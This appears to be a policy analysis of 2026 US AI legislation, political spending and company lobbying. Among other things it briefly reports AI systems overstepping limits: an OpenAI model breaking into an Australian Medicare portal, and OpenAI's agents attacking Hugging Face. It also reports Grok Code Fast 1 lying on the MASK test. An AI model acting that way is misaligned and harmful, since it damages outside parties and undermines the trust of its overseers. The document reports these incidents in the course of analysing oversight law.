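| Group | Main known backers | Scale | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
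| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Said it raised $125 million in 2025 | A single, light national standard in place of state laws |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | Planned to spend $65 million | State candidates who are friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action and allied super PACs | Anthropic, with $20 million | Aimed to raise $50 million to $75 million | Candidates in both parties who support AI safeguards |

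The figures in the third column measure different things (money a group said it had raised, a spending plan and a fundraising goal), so adding them would be misleading. They also date from early in the election year. Still, they show that the industry's side began with far more money. Anthropic's gift was about a sixth of what Leading the Future reported for 2025.

The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's. The distinction matters legally but may matter less to a legislator who knows that OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors to a committee opposing state AI laws. Meanwhile, Lehane was praising state laws as a route to a national standard. OpenAI's public position and its president's donations do not strictly contradict each other, since both are aimed at a single federal rule, but they put very different kinds of pressure on state legislators.

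Amodei says openly that Anthropic funded opposition to Leading the Future, according to 华尔街见闻. In June he had also promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals on testing and job losses, without naming a sum.

### What the spending changed

Campaign spending is much easier to measure than its effect on who wins. The Democratic primary in North Carolina's fourth congressional district in March 2026 is probably the best early case for an effect. A super PAC allied with Public First Action spent about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who beat Nida Allam by about one percentage point. A large advertising campaign could easily have decided a race that close, but so could almost any other factor, including other groups' spending and Foushee's incumbency.

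Counting winners is no better a measure of the money's effect. Leading the Future supported two former members of Congress, Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois primaries that month. Bean won and Jackson lost, but those results don't show whether the money helped Bean or was wasted on Jackson. Committees often choose candidates who are likely to win anyway, because donors like to see a good record and a grateful candidate is more useful in office.

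The general election in November is even harder to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress, and a national swing toward one party elects many candidates regardless of what AI groups spend on them. Campaign research also gives reason to expect small effects. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that mail, phone calls and visits had an average persuasive effect of about zero in American general elections, where voters mostly followed their party. Effects were larger in some primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels, so the AI groups' money probably mattered more in the spring than in November.

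Even if the money did win an election, the result would be weak evidence of what voters think of AI. Many of the groups' advertisements dealt with immigration, Trump or the cost of living, and a voter persuaded by one of them has not endorsed a position on model testing or preemption.

The spending may influence legislators more than voters. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Any other legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill could then expect millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Some may have quietly dropped the idea, which election results would not show. Public First Action's money could have the opposite effect, because sponsors would know that somebody would help defend them.

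The three channels will overlap in the new Congress. When the companies lobby legislators, the legislators will know who paid for advertisements in their races. Amodei has said that he will personally lobby for strong safeguards in the states and in Washington over the coming months.

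## What Congress has taken up from the proposals

During the second half of 2026, the main AI bills in Congress became stricter on frontier developers and left more power to the states. The leading draft in June would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, and left unclear what the government could do about a dangerous model. The three leading proposals in December would all let the Commerce Department block a model, and none would override stronger state laws. Congress has passed none of them.

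### The Great American AI Act and its successor

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4 as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Its rules for frontier developers closely followed the state laws. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, as in California. Future of Privacy Forum found some differences, including the draft's exemption for any developer earning $50 million or less. The state laws have no such minimum for their basic duties.

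The draft also covered cybersecurity, fraud, education and employment. DLA Piper noted that it incorporated several existing bipartisan bills, including a longstanding one to establish CAISI by statute. OpenAI also asked for such a law that week, but the idea had reached Congress long before OpenAI's blueprint.

Opposition to the draft came from two directions. The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it on the day of its release, saying in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, objected to preemption in a story carried by ArcaMax, arguing that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts." The White House, meanwhile, had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside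 the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

On July 23 the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, backed by three Republicans and three Democrats. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the new text cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public registry of developers. It also narrowed preemption. The bill would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, but would generally leave states in charge of how people deploy and use AI, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

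The bill went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). That left little time to consider it before the midterms, since Congress is away for most of August and members campaign for much of the autumn.

### The Senate talks

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported on September 14 that senators were working on a different bargain. Negotiators wanted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models. In return, the bill would override state AI laws.

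Two days later ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders with three minimum demands: that government set binding safety standards, that independent audits be mandatory, and that states remain free to go further than Congress. The draft that Reuters described could have met the first two demands but not the third.

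Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of progress to the absence of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation. The White House accord of September 29 then gave Republican leaders an alternative to passing a law. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) said that a reported bill from Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar still seemed far from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill between the election and January.

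Preemption was probably the main obstacle to an agreement before the election. It was the main thing the bills offered Republicans and the industry, but many Democrats and safety groups disliked it more than any other provision. Democrats also had reason to wait because, given their prospects in the midterms, they could expect a better deal in 2027.

### The revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act in November with two important changes, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The new bill made federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, and it recognized recursive self-improvement as a new kind of catastrophic risk. The changes weakened the bill's political support. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan has said that the two are still talking.

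The revised bill relies on independent verification organizations, private bodies that check developers' models and safety practices. In the July version, an under secretary at the Commerce Department would license them. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so verifiers would have no federal limit on acceptable risk to apply. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three.

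The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes three tiers of developers in the July version: frontier, large and very large. All of them would publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. The independent verification duties would apply to very large developers.

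Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and help enforce the penalties.

The under secretary could also change the coverage thresholds, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. California's officials do not have this power. The analysis lists so many other duties for the under secretary that its complaint about how little the Act does to create the office is fair.

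The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do. It counts stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. Under this definition, OpenAI might have had to report its model's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal, if breaking into an outside system without being asked counts as a loss of control. The definition is still weak on misuse. It would probably not cover a campaign like the 2025 espionage with Claude Code, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

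### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That description fits at least the way officials handled GPT-5.6.

The bill would also rely on independent verification organizations for testing. Combining this with required approval before release is risky because qualified evaluators are scarce, and if they were overloaded, safe models would be delayed along with dangerous ones. The shortage matters less under the FRONTIER Act, which does not make every release wait for approval.

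Schiff had shown interest in a company proposal before he introduced the bill. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation." He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere. He did not name Amodei, who had made that proposal the same month.

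### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors are Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy of Utah, a Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later, but have not introduced the bill.

The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), companies would also have to report incidents and could face civil penalties. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, and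 Maloy stressed that it left Utah room to set its own safeguards.

CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs it uses to develop them. It could require a specified level of human oversight too. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. Hugging Face would have had a strong claim under this rule after OpenAI's agents attacked it. The rule would do much less for victims of misuse. If a criminal directed a model to attack a hospital, the model would be doing what its user intended, so the patients would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

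The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, but most other measures would not apply for 18 months. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. The emergency power would cover part of this gap, but until the government's evaluators were in place, the secretary would depend mostly on companies and outside testers for evidence of danger.

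### The bills compared with the company plans

| Proposal | Who tests models | Who decides what is safe enough | Can government block a model? | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal standard | Yes | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The regulator, when it approves a release | Yes, by withholding approval | Remain |
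| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government | Yes, including by emergency order | Remain |
| Anthropic, June framework | The developer, then a private evaluator | The developer, subject to the evaluator's findings | Yes, probably through a court | Displaced only where a strong federal law takes over the same function |
| OpenAI, June blueprint | The developer, then CAISI | The developer, after CAISI's recommendations | No | Displaced on the same frontier safety risks |
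| Hassabis, July essay | An industry-funded standards body | The standards body | A failed model would stay off the market, once tests became mandatory | He prefers national rules |

The closest match is between Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act, since both combine published safety documents, private evaluators and government power to stop a model. This similarity does not show that Anthropic shaped the bill. The bill's disclosure rules resemble laws that California and New York had already passed, and its 72-hour deadline matches New York and Illinois, whereas Anthropic asked for 15 days. Private verifiers also have supporters outside the AI companies, including Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom. He praised the July bill and called for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

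In one case, Congress proposed a power before Anthropic asked for it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. Anthropic's June framework covered only deployment, and Amodei did not ask for power over training until November.

The SAFE AI draft has much in common with Amodei's November outline, including evaluators inside companies, control over internal use and limits on the pace of development. The two texts appeared within days of each other, so neither is likely to be based on the other, though congressional staff may have drawn on Amodei's September essay. The draft goes further than the companies have gone voluntarily, because their current evaluators are private groups working by invitation. In August, ARI had asked for government examiners.

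Licensing under the MONITOR Act resembles both what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023 and what he called "disastrous" in 2025. It is also fairly close to the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan, but it uses a federal regulator instead of an industry body.

The SAFE AI draft is more specific about liability than OpenAI's blueprint, which offers only one principle and no workable standard, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed.

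The most important company request missing from all three bills is preemption, which OpenAI wanted and even Anthropic would have accepted in exchange for a strong federal law. The bills also reject OpenAI's position that government should evaluate models but leave the release decision to the developer. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department rather than adopt the industry-funded body Hassabis proposed.

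### How the companies have responded

Companies reacted most clearly to the earlier texts, the Obernolte–Trahan draft and the one under negotiation in the Senate, both of which would have overridden some state law. OpenAI praised much of the Obernolte–Trahan draft and backed the Senate talks. Anthropic was skeptical of the talks and by October was circulating its own draft bill.

Neither company's reaction to those texts is a position on the December bills, which are very different. Lehane promised to back serious bills even if OpenAI would have designed them differently. The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would test that promise because both give government control over releases. The SAFE AI draft would enact much of what Amodei asked for in November, so Anthropic would find it hard to explain not supporting it or at least proposing specific changes. Google's position is harder to predict because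 Hassabis wanted a voluntary start and an industry-funded body, and the bills offer neither.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the bill furthest from what the company leaders want. According to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Amodei and Altman have both proposed limits on AI progress, but they intend to keep building more capable systems.

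### Passage in the 2027 Congress

All three main proposals will have to start again in January, when the new Congress begins. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats could therefore pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would be four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills.

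Overriding a veto would be much harder. If every member voted, it would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join a united Democratic Party, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue," Hashim and Irwin reported. An emergency power to stop a dangerous model may therefore attract more Republicans and have a better chance of passing than licensing or strict liability. That power would be worth having, but it would work poorly without testing to identify dangerous models.

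A bill can become law without Trump's endorsement if he neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a defense or spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto. Republicans might still demand preemption in return for their votes, which would revive the dispute that stalled the bills in 2026.

Committee leaders will shape any bill that goes forward. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and its likely next chair, published a framework with six principles for AI governance in October, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). California also unveiled new proposals in November, which Hashim and colleagues described as sweeping. They include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors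 in AI laboratories. If California acts before Congress, companies will have a stronger reason to want a federal law that overrides the state's.

Even if Congress agreed quickly and Trump signed the SAFE AI Act, the strongest bill, in July 2027, most of its requirements would not take effect until January 2029, the month his term ends.

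## Whether the companies' advocacy serves the public or themselves

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve an industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he also had an interest in the dispute. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the main duties in California's law applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.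 The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The capture argument has four steps:

1. The companies know most about the risks, so officials depend on them.
2. The rules they propose would cost them less than their rivals.
3. Their warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from other harms.
4. The resulting law therefore favors them.

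Critics who want less regulation expect the companies' advocacy to produce strict rules that keep competitors out, while critics who want more, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), expect weak rules that let the companies judge themselves.

In early 2024, before any state had a frontier safety law, policy experts worried more about weak rules than about companies using rules against competitors. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of those thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

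Wei and colleagues call a policy captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence produced it. By that definition, lobbying for a good law is not capture. Most of their interviewees did not think US policy had been captured yet. The researchers used a small sample, chosen partly for convenience, so the study records informed worries but does not measure how often industry influence worked.

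### How much officials depend on the companies

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise often get it from dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. In 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda. In nine, they said companies managed information, usually by withholding it. One example was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

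A company could also overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else has the staff to check. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared the groups, controlling for comment length. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

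Tran and colleagues found little evidence that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. But they counted citations and did not measure whether officials acted on them. Companies also meet privately with officials, and counting citations can't reveal evidence that a company kept to itself.

Governments do depend on the companies for expertise, but they can reduce that dependence by paying for their own experts, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute. OpenAI has asked Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which suggests that it doesn't want to keep officials ignorant, though CAISI would still develop its tests partly with the companies.

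### Whether the rules would hurt rivals

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, believes that some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that lock out smaller competitors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that Amodei's essay would bring similar accusations.

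Fixed costs do favor large firms. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue from a company with $5 billion in annual revenue and 3.3% from one with $600 million. It would take all the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million, but Anthropic's thresholds would exempt that start-up unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. The rivals with the most to lose are therefore companies just above the threshold, not the start-ups Sacks wanted to protect.

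ARI's August plan is a useful comparison with Anthropic's because ARI sells no models, although its president also runs a political group that Anthropic funds. ARI's plan would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A start-up that spent $150 million on such a model would have to follow ARI's rules, but Anthropic's plan would exempt it if its AI revenue and research budget were small. Anthropic's plan is therefore a poor way to burden small competitors.

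The Next Web criticized OpenAI's September requests, arguing that well-resourced laboratories already do everything on the list, so a law would cost them little and force smaller companies to build a compliance department. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also suspected that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law. Lehane answers part of this criticism by limiting the rules to a handful of laboratories.

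The claim about existing practice is also wrong on at least one point. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The rule Lehane proposed three months later would have required OpenAI to warn the organizations whose systems its models broke into, which it had been slow to do in the Medicare case.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that big technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out in recent decades and have more often exploited existing rules.

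The charge of self-interest is more convincing for Anthropic's proposals on chips and distillation. Tighter export controls would slow its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would protect its products from cheaper copies. Both measures may still be justified on security grounds, but because Anthropic would benefit commercially, Congress should ask for evidence from people who do not compete with Chinese laboratories.

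### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

The companies' lists of severe risks leave out many other risks. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI safety priorities follow company-led initiatives, and that addiction and the loss of human skills therefore get too little attention. One academic told Wei and colleagues that a focus on generated text and images had allowed police, military and surveillance uses to be ignored.

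The Future of Life Institute noted that families have already sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before the users died by suicide. A law limited to incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries would not cover such cases.

However, legislators have addressed other harms while debating catastrophic risks. Congress and the states acted on sexual deepfakes before they acted on frontier safety. OpenAI's list of risks is narrow, but the company endorsed California's bill on children's use of companion chatbots.

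A better criticism is that the companies should not decide alone which risks count as severe. ARI includes four categories similar to the companies' and adds harmful manipulation, including large-scale influence campaigns by foreign states. OpenAI has documented such campaigns on its service, but its blueprint does not list them among the severe risks.

### Whether the resulting law favors the companies

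Companies have had some success in preventing regulation altogether. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies or their allies in government can undermine oversight, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

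These counts are only a rough guide. The researchers' own group had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The two people who read each article agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 and disagreed completely on 35 before settling their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues also count breaches of copyright and privacy law, which may be serious misconduct but are not necessarily capture. They say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

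The outcome in Washington so far supports the fear that the companies' advocacy will lead to weak regulation more than the fear that it will lead to strict rules that hurt start-ups. The companies have a voluntary accord that they helped write, and no federal statute requires them to test a frontier model. Industry influence is only part of the explanation, because Trump has his own reasons for opposing regulation and several of the companies say they want a law.

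State laws serve both the companies and the public. They require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, a practice the companies began voluntarily. CSIS describes the result as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies." Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that legislators had to build on the industry's approach to get anything passed. The laws leave the companies too much control over their own standards, but they give the public disclosure and penalties it did not have before.

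The main bills in Congress have since moved away from what the companies asked for on state law and from what OpenAI asked for on blocking power. If one of these bills becomes law, it will be hard to describe it as the law OpenAI wanted.

### The promises that companies weakened

The companies' own conduct is the best evidence that outside standards are needed. ARI accuses Anthropic, OpenAI and Google of weakening or sidestepping their safety promises, but it gives no examples. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, gives several.

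In February 2026 Anthropic openly dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before suitable safeguards were ready. It explained that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The new version of the policy contains recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

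Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. His account suggests that a voluntary promise can make a company's safety tests less trustworthy, because admitting that a system has those capabilities may cost the company months of sales.

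OpenAI relied on a disputed reading of its rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The model was its first with a "High" rating for cyber capability. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Two outside experts who examined the text disagreed.

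Whether **Google** followed its own framework is harder to judge. The framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. An updated version of Deep Think scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said Deep Think ran on. Google first pointed to its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had carried out more. It may therefore have kept its promise, but it had published nothing that would let outsiders check.

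The clearest breach was by xAI, which ARI's charge does not cover. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on it. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

ARI is right about Anthropic and probably right about OpenAI, but the case against Google is unproven. The Future of Life Institute goes further and concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. OpenAI's published framework partly supports this. Since April 2025, it has let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would announce the change.

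The companies still show some restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed major training in the autumn of 2026, but each chose when to stop and when to start again, and nobody outside the companies could have required either step.

### Three tests of sincerity

Nobody can observe a chief executive's motives, but some of a company's actions are better evidence of them than speeches are. One is supporting a rule that would hurt the company, since it is easy to support a rule that wouldn't. It also matters how the company responds when a general idea becomes a bill with definitions and penalties, and whether it asks for the same things in private as in public.

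| Company | A rule that would hurt it | Conduct on specific bills | Public and private positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supports federal power to block its models, and a delay before it uses them in research | Sought changes to S.B. 1047, then gave cautious support; endorsed S.B. 53 and S.B. 315 | Its private draft bill was weaker than its public framework |
| OpenAI | Supports audits and incident reports, but not power to block a release | Opposed S.B. 1047; endorsed S.B. 315 and four California bills in 2026 | Asked the Senate for licensing in 2023 while seeking lighter rules in Europe |
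| Google | Supports mandatory tests, but only after a voluntary period | Opposed S.B. 1047; its trade groups opposed S.B. 53 and S.B. 315 | Hassabis asks for oversight while trade groups fight bills |
| Meta | Supports voluntary audits | Opposed S.B. 1047; its trade groups opposed the RAISE Act and S.B. 315 | Mostly consistent opposition |
| Microsoft | Proposed licensing in 2023 | Reportedly wanted the 2025 moratorium on state laws | The moratorium is hard to reconcile with licensing |
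| xAI | Musk supported S.B. 1047 | No public stance on S.B. 53, S.B. 315 or the RAISE Act | Too little evidence |

Anthropic does best on the first test. It still wanted government to have blocking power after officials had used another law to shut down two of its models. Clark's interest in outside regulators also predates Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), written while Clark worked at OpenAI, proposed that government set the safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Anthropic's June framework keeps the private evaluators but does not have government set the acceptable level of risk. The draft bill that leaked in October is the strongest evidence against Anthropic, because the company gave congressional offices a weaker text than the one it had shown the public.

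OpenAI's positions have changed with events. In January 2025, a week before Trump returned to office, it published an economic blueprint that ARI's *Star-Spangled AI* described as an attempt to woo the new administration. The blueprint asked for complete preemption of state safety rules and offered few safety obligations in return. In September 2026, Lehane endorsed bills that the company had earlier declined to support. Trump still opposed regulation, so by then OpenAI was not simply following the White House.

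The timing of the endorsements makes them weaker evidence. California's legislature had already passed the four bills when Lehane announced his support, so OpenAI could influence only the governor's decision. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" S.B. 53, but the Future of Life Institute had recorded no public stance from the company on that bill. In 2025 OpenAI had urged Newsom to align California with federal and global rules rather than add separate requirements. According to The Next Web, it had said nothing about a Florida proposal that would let the state suspend an AI company's operations. Its support for outside audits in Illinois is more persuasive because audits impose a continuing cost on OpenAI.

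OpenAI's advocacy is the least consistent. In 2023 it argued in Europe that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict duties unless someone adapted them for particular uses. The same year, Altman asked the Senate for licensing. He meant it only for future systems, but European officials and American senators still heard very different requests. OpenAI's blueprint supports mandatory safety testing before release, but Leading the Future, the political group that Greg Brockman funds personally, campaigns against it.

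Much of Google's opposition to specific bills comes through its trade groups. Members don't always share a trade group's position, but several people told Wei and colleagues that such groups usually oppose AI regulation and that large companies may have more control over them. Google could settle the question by endorsing a bill in its own name. Meta has been more straightforward, because it has mostly opposed binding safety rules in public as well.

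The Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion about Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, writing that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior." Its judgment isn't neutral, since the institute campaigns for stricter AI rules and one of its seven reviewers leads Encode, a group that lobbies on these bills. But the legislative record it compiled is specific enough for others to check.

### Why a self-interested proposal can still be good

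Terry complained in National Review that Amodei had asked Washington to "implement his own proposed regulations on all frontier AI companies." A company can benefit from a law that restricts it if the law also restricts its competitors. That is a reason to read Amodei's proposals carefully, but it does not show that they are bad.

Suppose developers A and B can each wait to release a model until their safety work is done or rush it to market. The numbers below are made up. The first in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

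| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A rushes | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

Whatever B does, A gains more by rushing (10 instead of 8 if B waits, 5 instead of 2 if B rushes). B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 5 each. Now suppose a law imposes a fine of 4 on any developer that rushes. Rushing then brings A only 6 if B waits and 1 if B rushes, so waiting is better in both cases. Both wait and get 8 each. The public also benefits from fewer accidents, which the table doesn't include.

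Anthropic gave essentially this explanation for dropping its pause commitment, and it makes the request for a law more believable. The reasoning fails if enforcement is weak or if an important competitor is beyond the law's reach, as a foreign open-weight developer may be.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a related result with a more detailed model, in which one company builds a general-purpose system and others adapt it for particular uses. Suitable safety standards for both groups act as a commitment that can improve both safety and performance. Weak standards that apply only to the companies adapting the system can make it less safe than it would be with no regulation. The result is theoretical, but it suggests a risk in proposals that regulate the uses of AI and not its developers. Some of the experts in the 2024 interviews said companies were pushing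 for this kind of regulation.

Congress can look for self-interest by comparing the companies' plans with those of outsiders who want similar rules. ARI and Anthropic agree on published safety frameworks, outside checks and some power to stop a dangerous model. They disagree mainly about who controls the important decisions. Under ARI's plan, government would set the minimum standards and could never lower protection. If private evaluators later joined the government's examiners, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

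ARI objected on the same grounds that the Obernolte–Trahan draft let laboratories with "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems" decide first whether to release a high-risk model. The companies' expertise is most useful for deciding what to test and how. Their interests conflict most with the public's over who chooses the evaluator, how much risk is acceptable and whether a model may go on sale, so Congress should take those three decisions away from them.
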